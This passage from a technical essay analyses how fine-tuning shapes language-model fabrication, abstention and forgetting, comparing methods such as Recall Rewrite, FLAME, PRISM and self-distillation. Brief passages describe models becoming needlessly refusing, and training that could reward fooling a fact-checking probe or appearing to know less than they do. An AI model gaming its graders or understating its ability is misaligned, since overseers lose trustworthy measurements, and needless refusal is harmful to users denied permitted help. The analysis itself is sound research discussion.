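None of this explains why a model names a birthplace for a painter it has never learned about. Copied answering is a natural explanation for that error, but it doesn't explain mistakes about Milan well, because a model that has retained Milan's location and has a strong tendency to answer should output "Italy". The experiment with invented places therefore counts against copied answering as the cause of forgetting. It doesn't test whether copied answering causes fabrication, because the base model could already answer all the test questions and the researchers did not count abstentions.

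In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, which covers the missing case, relabeling unfamiliar questions changed how models answered other unfamiliar questions. Forgetting can't explain this, since the base model mostly couldn't answer those questions before fine-tuning. But the habit might spread through the associative memory. If the keys for unfamiliar names share something, such as a signal that the model doesn't recognize them, an answer learned for one name will leak to the others. Copied answering and interference could then both result from the same kind of update.

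The controlled test in *Stick to What You Know* also suggests that the errors come from copied answering. Training on unknown claims nearly eliminated refusals to write biographies, even though every training set contained the same examples of refusing. Damaged memory is unlikely to explain the drop, because losing facts should make a model refuse more often.

Becker and colleagues' questions about invented concepts help answer this because the model had no stored facts about them to lose. The model trained only on known claims scored 74.1, and the ordinary SFT model scored 56.4, on a measure that combines how many of these questions a model refused with how often its refusals were justified. The models trained on more unknown claims refused no more of these questions than the ordinary SFT model did, even though their training data included examples of refusing.

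Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring copied answering and damaged memory together, in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on small numbers of new facts and tested it on 21,036 questions. They counted its refusals and, separately, how many of its 2,732 HighlyKnown facts became Unknown.

| Fine-tuning data | Refusals | HighlyKnown facts that became Unknown |
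|---|---|---|
| None | 3,189 | – |
| 1 new fact | 758 | 5 |
| 1 new fact and 10 known facts | 0 | 153 |
| 10 new facts | 0 | 409 |

After Pletenev and colleagues trained a model on a single new fact, it lost three quarters of its refusals but almost none of the facts it knew best. So a model can stop abstaining without forgetting much. But the results don't show that unknown facts caused the change. Adding ten known facts to the training removed the remaining refusals, so practice at giving short answers may be enough to cause it. Pletenev and colleagues didn't report a run with known facts alone.

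The forgetting in this study also took more than one form. In the two runs with ten new facts and at most one known fact per new fact, the models repeated a few answers, giving "Alençon" 9,393 times. One of these overused answers replaced the right one in 25 to 29 percent of the cases where a HighlyKnown fact became Unknown. This pattern looks more like a collapse toward a few outputs than confusion between similar places.

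One experiment could measure both errors by repeating the test with invented places and giving the model a way to abstain. Every fine-tuning dataset would include the same thousand questions about obscure real places, answered with "I don't know". The rest would consist of known places, invented places with identifiers or invented places with name-like strings. Researchers would then ask about known cities and about other obscure villages, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. If interference causes forgetting and copied answering causes fabrication, the results should look like this:

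| Rest of the fine-tuning data | Wrong answers about known cities | Invented answers about unknown villages |
|---|---|---|
| Known places | Few | Few |
| Invented places with identifiers | Few | Many, unless the habit is tied to codes |
| Invented places with name-like strings | Many | Many |

We could test the exception by asking the model about codes that were not in the training data. If it names a country for a new code but abstains on an unknown village, it has learned a habit that applies only to codes.

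A further version could keep the name-like strings but pair all of them with "I don't know". Copied answering predicts that the model would then invent few answers about villages. The associative memory account predicts that the model might also begin to say it doesn't know where Milan is, because every update would push Milan toward the same response and the pushes would add up, whereas pushes toward random countries partly cancel. Gekhman and colleagues may have seen a mild form of this when their model stopped giving some right answers after they relabeled unknown facts with "I don't know".

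## What does an imitator do when it knows more than the demonstrator?

A base model is trained on far more text than any labeler has read, so it may have learned facts that she has to look up, gets wrong or gives up looking for. In SFT, that extra knowledge lowers the loss only where it helps predict her answers.

Suppose the model is 95 percent sure from pre-training that a painter was born in Ghent, and gives Bruges the other 5 percent. This time the labelers have no catalogue. On questions like this one, they write "I don't know" 40 percent of the time, name the right city 50 percent of the time and name the other city 10 percent of the time. The best imitator then answers as follows:

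| Answer | Model's belief | Best imitator's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ghent | 95% | 48% |
| Bruges | 5% | 12% |
| "I don't know" | – | 40% |

The 48 percent is 0.95 × 50 percent plus 0.05 × 10 percent, since a few labelers would write Ghent even if Bruges were right. If the model's beliefs are well calibrated, the clone gives the right answer only 46 percent of the time, although it could be right 95 percent of the time by always saying Ghent. But its average loss is 0.97 nats, the lowest possible. A model that wrote Ghent 95 percent of the time, Bruges 4 percent and "I don't know" 1 percent would have an average loss of 2.25 nats.

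If the clone always chooses the most probable next token, that happens to fix this example. Since 60 percent of the labelers named a city, the clone begins with "He" and goes on to "Ghent". If 60 percent had abstained instead, the same rule would make it say "I don't know" every time, though it would be just as sure of Ghent.

The clone also copies needless lookups, searching for facts it could have recalled. This wastes time and money, but copied errors do more harm because they give people false answers that the model has the information to reject.

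### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that the training objective favors because it is probable under the model's training text. By contrast, when OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the product is 152,643), it had not learned multiplication well enough. A closer fit to the training text should reduce errors like that but increase imitative falsehoods. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

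TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model answered 58 percent of them truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. The largest models in a family were generally the least truthful, and one was 17 percent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

Two features of the test probably exaggerated this trend. About half of the questions were those left after the researchers discarded any that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. They also counted "I don't know" and irrelevant remarks as truthful, which helps small models that say little of substance. However, larger models did better on control questions that had the same syntax but involved no misconception, so imitation is still a good explanation for much of the trend.

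The trend has since ended. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that even base models seem to improve with size. Chat models score well above base models of similar general ability, which the update attributes to post-training. Kalai and colleagues also credit post-training with reducing common misconceptions. An effect from post-training fits the original theory, because fine-tuning changes whom the model imitates. The improvement in base models is harder to explain. Larger models may be better at inferring from the prompt that a careful writer would answer, but the update doesn't test this.

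It is also unclear how much of a high score reflects truthfulness. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could get 79.6 percent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that pairs one right answer with one wrong one. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that six features of an answer's wording still identify it as right or wrong 68.9 percent of the time. The most useful feature was the number of negations, since correcting a myth usually takes a "no" or a "not". A model that merely preferred denials would therefore look more truthful than it is.

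### Learning from a weaker teacher

A base model sees popular misconceptions many times in pre-training. A fine-tuning dataset is much smaller, and a student that starts out more capable than its teacher may not learn the teacher's mistakes as thoroughly as it learned those misconceptions.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in the labeler's role. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger base model on the results. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

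$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned standard language tasks from a model at the level of GPT-2, released in 2019. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10 percent.

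A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would do no better than the teacher. The student does better only because it has not yet learned to imitate the teacher fully. It already has some grasp of the task from pre-training, and the teacher's correct labels fit that understanding, while the mistakes often follow no pattern it can easily detect. Larger students agreed with the teacher's mistakes less than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. But with more training they picked up some of the mistakes. On the ChatGPT task, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before it had seen all the data once.

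Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of mistake in the labels while holding their accuracy fixed. When they flipped labels at random, students became much more accurate than the labels. This is expected, because if 30 percent of the labels in a yes-or-no task are randomly wrong, the right answer is still the more likely label for every question. When they built the teacher from a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its mistakes, the student hardly improved on it. In the most extreme test, they made imitation trivial by adding the teacher's label to every prompt, and the average gap recovered was 0.002.

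So a student should ignore a labeler's occasional typing errors but may well learn her habit of naming the nearest large city when she isn't sure. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the distinction precise for a simple student that can only combine fixed features linearly. Let *e*∥ be the part of the teacher's error that such a combination can reproduce, and *A* the squared error that the student would have even with correct labels. After training on the teacher's labels, its expected squared error is

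$$A + \lVert e_{\parallel} \rVert^2$$

The rest of the teacher's error has no effect. In one example, teachers with an average squared error of 5 produce a student that is either better than they are, with an error of 3, or worse, with an error of 6, depending only on whether it can represent their larger mistakes.

Whether a student outperforms its teacher also depends on the amount of data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that a linear student can beat a teacher of equal capacity, but only if the number of labels is intermediate. With too few labels, the student learns too little about the task, and with too many, it learns the teacher's noise. The paper cites a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which additional teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage. *From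 Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports a similar pattern over the course of training. Given plentiful data, a nonlinear student network corrected wrong labels early on but could get worse with further training.

Developers can recover more of the gap by not training the student purely to imitate the teacher. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that favors the student's confident predictions even when the teacher disagrees. With their weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the median gap recovered on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead tries to identify which of the teacher's labels are correct, because students otherwise inherit the teacher's systematic mistakes.

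In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better methods. The task was again to judge which chat answer people prefer, with a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered at most 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days. One of their methods, which recovered 93 percent, gives little weight to a label when a probe of the student's internal activity contradicts it. The agents could check their scores on the test data without limit, so they may have fitted their methods partly to that test. The best method did also work on mathematics and coding, but another, which had recovered 78 percent, gave no measurable improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

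### Outvoting the demonstrators

A model can also surpass its demonstrators by combining many of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) first prove that plain imitation can't beat the best demonstrator if all the demonstrators answer the same mix of questions, because a perfect clone's average score is then the average of theirs.

The result changes if developers lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most probable answers. At temperature τ, it gives each answer a probability of

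$$p_\tau(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near zero makes it choose the most probable answer almost every time. Suppose each labeler names the right city for about 40 percent of painters, and the labelers' errors are independent and spread evenly over six wrong cities. For each painter, the right city then gets about 40 percent of the answers and each wrong city about 10 percent. The clone is right 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 73 percent at 0.5, and almost always near zero, where it effectively gives the answer that would win a vote among the labelers.

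Zhang and colleagues tested this with small language models trained on records of online chess games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature near zero, both played at a rating of about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, probably ones where individual players tend to blunder in different ways.

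A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The moves in its training games were less varied. The researchers also suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Voting removes random mistakes but can't supply an idea that none of the players had.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20 percent of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest. A model fine-tuned on the experts' writing answered over 80 percent of questions correctly when it chose the most probable answer, but close to 20 percent when it sampled at a temperature of 1.

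Errors with a common cause don't cancel out. Suppose the pay rule makes checking unprofitable, so 60 percent of the labelers name Bruges, where the painter is known to have worked, and 40 percent correctly name Ghent. The clone is right 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 31 percent of the time at 0.5, and almost never near zero. Lowering the temperature removes independent errors but makes shared ones worse, and hiring more labelers under the same rule doesn't help. Comparing the labelers doesn't reveal a shared error either, as Li and Cai point out.

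Abstentions add up in the same way, because labelers who don't know the answer all write much the same thing. If more than half of the labelers abstain, the clone will also abstain when sampled at a low temperature, even if every labeler who answered was right.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, and describe another way around the problem. If people write mostly about what they know, the training text on each subject comes mainly from those who understand it. Lawyers, for example, comment on legal questions more often than others do. The clone can then outperform every individual without voting. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that everyone answers the same questions. Text from the internet has some of this self-selection, but a company loses it by assigning each question to whichever labeler is free.

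### Knowledge missing from the answers

If a clone says "I don't know" or repeats a common mistake, a test that grades only its answers can't show whether it lacks the fact or is accurately imitating someone who lacked it. The weak-to-strong experiments avoid this problem by also fine-tuning the student on correct labels to measure what it can do. In cases where a student recovered half of the gap, training on its teacher's labels produced only half of the improvement over the teacher that training on correct labels did.

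Other researchers have looked for unexpressed knowledge directly. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B's top answer was right for 17.2 percent of questions drawn from DBpedia, a database of facts, while the right answer was among its top five for 57.9 percent. The second figure probably overstates what the model knows, because five guesses will often include the right answer when a question has few plausible ones.

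*Inside-Out* (2025) uses a stricter test, counting knowledge as hidden if a score based on a model's internal activity ranks right answers above wrong ones more accurately than any score based on its outputs. The internal score was more accurate in all three models tested, by a relative average of 40 percent. In some cases, it ranked the answers perfectly, but the model practically never produced the right one in 1,000 attempts. Lowering the temperature or voting among the model's answers can't recover a fact that it almost never states.

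*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) provides an example closer to imitation. The researchers gave Minerva-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, prompts that asserted falsehoods about 25 facts in five ways each. The model went along with the falsehood in 29 of the 125 prompts, and in 25 of those the researchers could still read the true answer from its internal activity. The errors occurred mostly when the question took the falsehood for granted. People often answer such questions without challenging the premise, so a model could have learned this from them, but the study doesn't establish where the habit came from.

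These three studies show that models can hold facts they don't state, but they don't show that imitation is the reason, since a fact may simply be hard to retrieve. Gekhman and colleagues' relabeling experiment gives more direct evidence, because the model that learned to say "I don't know" also stopped giving some right answers. To measure the effect of the demonstrators' ignorance, researchers could fine-tune copies of one base model on answers from people who abstain at different rates, then briefly fine-tune each copy on correct answers to unrelated questions. Any right answers that returned would reflect facts the model already held.

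## Can fine-tuning keep a model's answers within what it knows?

Labelers can't see what a base model knows, so some of their answers will always include things it doesn't know. But a developer can test the model before fine-tuning and adapt the labelers' answers to what it knows, change how strongly the model learns from those answers, or score the model's own answers instead. Some of these methods reduce fabrication, and others reduce factual forgetting. The methods that reduce fabrication most also make the model say less.

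### Training on the model's own answers

For prompts that call for facts, FLAME, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, fine-tunes a model on its own answers, which it wrote without looking anything up. An already fine-tuned model first sorts the prompts. A request for a brief history of coffee needs facts, while a story about a pig that goes to the moon doesn't, so the story prompt keeps its human answer. For each factual prompt, the base model reads five similar prompts with their human answers and then writes ten answers of its own. These replace the human answer, and ordinary SFT follows.

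FLAME raised a 70-billion-parameter model's biography score from 44.7 to 49.5. The average biography contained about one fewer correct claim and seven fewer false ones. An AI judge rated the model's answers to general instructions about as good as those of a model trained only on human answers.

The gain did not carry over when *Stick to What You Know* repeated the procedure with Qwen3 4B, a smaller, newer model. The biography score was 33.4, compared with 34.1 for standard SFT. A base model's own answers include fabrications, and SFT trains the model to imitate them as readily as a labeler's facts.

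*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) adds a filter to remove them. A chat model writes ten texts about each person, and another model splits these into claims. A probe then reads the chat model's internal activity for each claim and predicts whether the claim is true. A third model joins the claims that pass into a new text. If none pass, the researchers put in a fixed refusal message instead. To train the probe, the researchers used claims about 250 other people, which they had labeled by checking them automatically against Wikipedia. They also compared other training texts, limiting them all to the same number of claims. For Mistral 7B, the biographies came out as follows:

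| Training text | Correct claims | Requests declined |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original chat model) | 29.6% | 1.2% |
| Introductions of Wikipedia articles | 54.9% | 26.9% |
| The model's own text, random claims | 53.4% | 28.5% |
| The model's own text, claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 27.6% |
| The model's own text, claims that the probe accepts | 76.6% | 29.3% |

Training on the model's own text worked no better than training on Wikipedia's until the researchers filtered it, which is consistent with FLAME's failure on Qwen3 4B. More surprisingly, the probe's selection contained more false claims than the selection checked against Wikipedia, yet training on it produced a more accurate model. A possible reason, based on Schulman's argument, is that training on a claim the model merely guessed gives it practice at guessing even when the claim is true, while training on a false claim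 it firmly believes does not.

Much of the improvement probably came from brevity and refusals. Even training on random claims raised accuracy by 24 points, about half of the total gain. The original chat model made 63.1 claims per biography, of which about 19 were correct. The model trained on the probe's selection made 10.5, of which about 8 were correct.

The filter also means that the model clones answers that passed a grader, in this case the probe. One round with a fixed probe gives the model little opportunity to exploit it, but over many rounds, training could favor claims that the probe scores as true, whether or not they are.

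### Cutting the claims the model can't support

Human answers also teach a model what a helpful answer includes, and the model loses this when it trains on answers it wrote itself. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, therefore keep the human answer but remove parts of it. GPT-4o splits the answer into claims, and a formula based on token probabilities measures how uncertain the base model is about each one. GPT-4o then rewrites the answer without the quarter of the claims that the base model is most uncertain about.

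This made Llama 3.1 8B more truthful, but a judge told to disregard truth rated it less helpful. Adding a dataset of more helpful answers had the opposite effect. The cutoff is also crude, because it removes a quarter of the claims whether the model knows nearly all of them or very few.

Recall Rewrite, the main method in *Stick to What You Know*, tests the base model's knowledge by asking it questions, as in the paper's controlled test. A stronger model then removes any claims the base model can't consistently recall, or replaces the whole answer with a refusal.

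The same paper tests Evidence Rewrite, which starts from the base model's own answer, as FLAME does. The base model first expands this answer into a longer one. GPT-4o mini then checks each claim against Wikipedia and writes a new answer from the supported claims. This table compares the methods on biographies of 500 people, with the false claims calculated from the published percentages:

| Training answers | Refusals | Correct claims | False claims | FActScore |
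|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers (standard SFT) | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 33.4 |
| Human answers without uncertain claims | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 76.4 |

Recall Rewrite's score is more than double that of standard SFT, but FActScore counts each refusal as fully correct. A fairer comparison uses the 248 people both models wrote about. Standard SFT averaged 14.7 correct and 15.6 false claims, so 49 percent of its claims were correct. Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 correct and 8.0 false claims, or 56 percent correct. If standard SFT had refused to write about the same 252 people as Recall Rewrite and kept its other answers, it would probably have scored between 70 and 75, so most of Recall Rewrite's advantage comes from its refusals.

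Recall Rewrite chose well which biographies to refuse. Standard SFT wrote biographies for 248 of the 252 people Recall Rewrite refused to write about, and in 224 of them fewer than 40 percent of the claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in the Eurovision Song Contest. Recall Rewrite refused only one biography that standard SFT got mostly right, that of the Brazilian politician Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

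The choices were worse on WildHalu, the test covering many kinds of subjects. Of the 55 refusals there, 8 were on subjects where at least 70 percent of standard SFT's claims were true. One was Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots. All 21 of standard SFT's claims about it were correct.

Whether the refusals are worthwhile depends on how much harm a false claim does. Suppose each correct claim in the biographies adds one point and each false claim subtracts *c* points. Cutting uncertain claims then scores 5,043 − 6,100*c*, and Recall Rewrite scores 2,561 − 2,000*c*, so Recall Rewrite is better if *c* is above about 0.6. If *c* is 1, cutting uncertain claims does more harm than good, while Recall Rewrite's score is still positive. For someone who checks every claim anyway, cutting uncertain claims is better, because it removes about a third of the false claims and almost none of the correct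 ones.

Recall Rewrite also made the model refuse some requests that need no facts. The model refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions, and most of these asked for creative writing, such as a joke about a man who works at the tax office. When it didn't refuse, it followed instructions as well as a model trained with standard SFT.

These needless refusals probably come from the stronger model that rewrote the training answers. It replaced 302 answers with refusals, and in 114 of them the test had removed at most a quarter of the factual claims. In seven, the test had removed no claims. One of the seven answered a logic puzzle that asked whether someone who has eaten no food today has eaten any pizza. Almost a third of the 302 answers contained code, compared with 14 percent of the answers that the model did not replace with refusals. Becker and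 colleagues suggest forbidding refusals when the test has removed no claims, which would be easy but would fix only those seven.

Using the stronger model to process 3,468 examples cost $43.98 in fees, or about 1.3 cents each. A million examples would cost roughly $12,700 at that rate. The base model also had to write about 400,000 short answers, two for each question. A developer who switches to another base model can reuse the claims and questions, which account for two thirds of the fees, but must collect new answers and rewrite the dataset.

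Testing the base model once, before fine-tuning, creates no incentive to understate what it knows, but repeating the test on each new version could. A version that answered badly would be trained on shorter demonstrations and more refusals, which are easy to predict and so lower the training loss. If the developer also chose between versions by their training loss, this would favor models that appear to know less than they do.

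### Recording doubt in the answer

Developers can also keep every claim and teach the model to say which ones it doubts. R-Tuning, an early method of this kind from 2023, tested a model on its training questions, then added a statement of certainty to the answers the model got right and a statement of uncertainty to the rest. Gekhman, Kang and their colleagues used a stricter version in their experiments, replacing the answers to questions the model didn't know with "I don't know".

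Wu and colleagues apply the idea to long answers in a method called UNIT. It leaves the human answer intact and adds a closing list of the claims the base model is uncertain about. In their tests, this did not significantly affect the truthfulness or helpfulness of the answer itself.

The warnings were not very informative. The researchers scored them by averaging the share of false claims that the model listed as uncertain and the share of true claims that it left off the list. A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, and the UNIT models scored between 50 and 55. Even with the best possible cutoff, the underlying measure of uncertainty would have reached only about 62 percent. UNIT avoids needless refusals, but a reader still has to check both the listed claims and the others.

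### Changing how the model learns

Rewriting a dataset takes many calls to a stronger model. Another approach is to leave the recorded answers alone and reduce the effect of their riskiest tokens. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, first mark the words in each answer that state facts and give each sentence a risk score between 0 and 1. A sentence also inherits the risk of any sentence it directly depends on. The training loss then becomes

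$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \alpha_t\left[-\log(1 - p_t)\right]$$

Here *p_t* is the probability of the recorded token, *N* is the number of tokens in factual passages, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weight α_t is zero outside those passages and normally grows with the risk. The added term lowers the probability of a risky token that ordinary SFT is raising.

The penalty applies only if the recorded token is the model's top choice and would stay so after its probability was cut by a fraction equal to the sentence's risk. Suppose a token has a probability of 90 percent, the next most likely token has 5 percent, and the sentence has a risk of 0.5. Halving the first token's probability to 45 percent frees 45 percentage points, which are shared among the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The second token would rise to 27.5 percent and still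 be less likely than the first, so the penalty applies. At a risk of 0.7, the first token would fall to 27 percent and the second would rise to 36.5 percent, so there is no penalty. The rule therefore exempts some of the riskiest tokens, including every token in a sentence with the maximum risk.

The average score on three factual tests rose slightly, from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3 4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3 8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the tests supplied retrieved passages with each question, and the third checked answers against a reference text. The tests mostly measured how well the models used information they were given, not what they did when they lacked it.

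Xu and colleagues also tried masking risky facts without the rule based on the model's top choice. This version scored 73.8 on Qwen3 4B, slightly below ordinary SFT. Masking may do little against fabrication. If training skips the loss on "Ghent" in the labeler's sentence about the painter, the model no longer learns that fact, but it still learns to begin with "He was born in" and then has to name some city. The risk scores also measure how well supported a claim is, not whether the model knows it, so a true and well-documented birthplace would pass as safe even if the model didn't know it.

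Factual forgetting calls for a different remedy, because its harm falls on facts outside the dataset. Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation. They fine-tune the model on known facts for one pass, which teaches it the format of the answers, and save a frozen copy. Training then continues on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions. Leaving out a temperature setting, the loss on each token is

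$$-\log p_\theta(y_t) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

With λ at 1, as in their experiments, the best prediction is halfway between the recorded answer and the copy's prediction. Suppose the copy gives Greece 2 percent and Italy 40 percent as the location of the invented city Bergadena, and the dataset says Greece. Ordinary SFT pushes Greece toward 100 percent, while self-distillation stops at 51 percent for Greece and 20 percent for Italy. Greece becomes the top answer, so the model has learned the fact, but with a much smaller change to the scores that Bergadena shares with Milan. However, when sampled at a temperature of 1, the model would still often place Bergadena elsewhere.

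In the experiment with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, self-distillation cut the loss of accuracy on other known facts from about 15 points to 2. The model learned the new facts almost as well as with ordinary SFT, with accuracy less than 1.5 points lower. Kaplan and colleagues also tried several methods that limit changes to the model's parameters instead of its predictions, but these left accuracy between 78 and 84 percent, compared with 91 for self-distillation. The main drawback of self-distillation is that it requires computing the frozen copy's predictions for every training example.

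A developer who doesn't need the model to learn new facts can train only its attention layers and freeze the rest. When the researchers did this, accuracy on the new facts was only 1.0 percent, but accuracy on other known facts ended at 93.1 percent, compared with 78.0 percent when they trained every parameter. Training only the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately, caused as much forgetting as training everything.

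Both remedies also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points below the highest in any run with ordinary SFT, 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 points with attention-only training. An AI judge preferred the self-distilled model's answers to a fixed comparison 52.3 percent of the time, against 50.5 percent for ordinary SFT and 47.2 percent for attention-only training.

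Neither remedy targets fabrication. If Schulman is right, attention-only training could encourage it, because the model learns the format of an answer from thousands of examples whose facts it never learns. But both remedies keep the recorded answers fixed, as PRISM does, so training does not reward the model for influencing anyone.

### Scoring the model's own answers

The later stages of training compare or score answers that the model itself has written. The developers of OLMo 3 released their 7-billion-parameter model after each stage, which let Becker and colleagues test them separately. SFT came first. Preference training followed, which makes the better of two answers more probable relative to the worse one, and then RL with rewards that a program can check. The table adds a model that Becker and colleagues trained from the same base with Recall Rewrite, and its two middle columns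 come from the published totals:

| Model | Refusals out of 500 | Correct claims per biography written | False claims per biography written | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 after SFT | 9 | 9.4 | 21.3 | 34.7 |
| OLMo 3 after preference training | 200 | 17.4 | 20.7 | 66.3 |
| OLMo 3 after RL | 229 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 72.4 |
| Recall Rewrite, SFT only | 120 | 9.8 | 10.9 | 56.6 |

Most of the new refusals appeared during preference training, not RL. The model still made 13 percent more correct claims in total after preference training than before it, because the biographies it did write had become much more detailed. RL then removed about four false claims per biography. Recall Rewrite lost more correct information and scored lower here, but it beat all three official versions on WildHalu, scoring 82.5 against 78.4 for the best of them. The official versions also learned from much larger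 datasets, so the comparison can't show which feature of the later stages caused the improvement.

Preference training can also make fabrication worse. When Lin and colleagues first used a reward for following instructions, which favored long and detailed answers, biographies gained on average 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 false ones. FLAME's second stage adds pairs of answers to factual prompts, which a program ranks by checking each claim against retrieved documents. The complete method produced 25.9 correct and 28.5 false claims per biography, compared with 24.6 and 35.0 for the standard versions of both stages.

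The source of the preferred answers made a large difference. In a pilot with a 7-billion-parameter model, Lin and colleagues trained one copy to prefer answers written with the help of a search system over those written without it. Its biography score fell to 23.5, far below the 35.7 from ordinary SFT on the search-assisted answers. Another copy learned to prefer the more accurate of its own answers and scored 41.6. Hidden information therefore does harm in preference training as well, and comparing only the model's own answers avoids that harm. But this training also rewards the model for writing whatever the fact checker accepts.

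RL can also discourage abstaining when its reward gives no credit for it. Shi, Zhao and Song found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) that ordinary RL on mathematics problems could cut refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80 percent. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B refused only 1 percent of questions such as where all aliens live.

To fix this, they made 10 percent of the training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a number that the solution needs. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer to an answerable problem or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and nothing otherwise. It then refused 94 percent of the impossible factual questions, up from 1 percent, although all the training problems were mathematical. Its accuracy fell from 90 to 88 percent on school mathematics and from 55 to 47 percent on harder competition problems. After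 the same training, a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters refused only 4 percent of unanswerable word problems.

The scoring rule helps explain the loss on hard problems. Suppose the model thinks a problem has a probability *u* of being unanswerable, and that it would solve it with probability *s* if it is answerable. Answering earns (1 − *u*)*s* points on average and refusing earns *u*, so refusing is better when

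$$s < \frac{u}{1 - u}$$

If a tenth of the problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, it should refuse any problem it has less than an 11 percent chance of solving. Many competition problems may fall below that level. If half are unanswerable, it should refuse every problem it can't tell apart from an unanswerable one.

But the rule gives the wrong incentive for the painter question. The model should assign a high probability to somebody having recorded his birthplace, so *u* is close to zero and even a wild guess earns more than "I don't know". The training mainly teaches a model to recognize questions that nobody can answer. To teach it to recognize gaps in its own knowledge, the reward has to make a wrong answer worse than abstaining, as in Schulman's proposal. The answerable questions in the tests were also all mathematical, so the results don't show how often Shi and colleagues'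 models would refuse factual questions they could answer.

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores the model's own text, falls between imitation and RL. In theory, it has a large advantage over learning from recorded demonstrations when the teacher makes random errors. The number of examples needed to learn from recordings of such a teacher can grow exponentially with the length of the task, but it grows only polynomially if the learner can query the teacher about its own attempts.

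This advantage doesn't extend to a teacher that has looked up the answer, whose predictions are well informed and not noisy. If the student has written "He was born in", such a teacher still trains it to name a city. If the gradient also counts later losses, the student can learn to avoid that opening, but it also gains an incentive to steer later text and, if it is an agent, the outside world.
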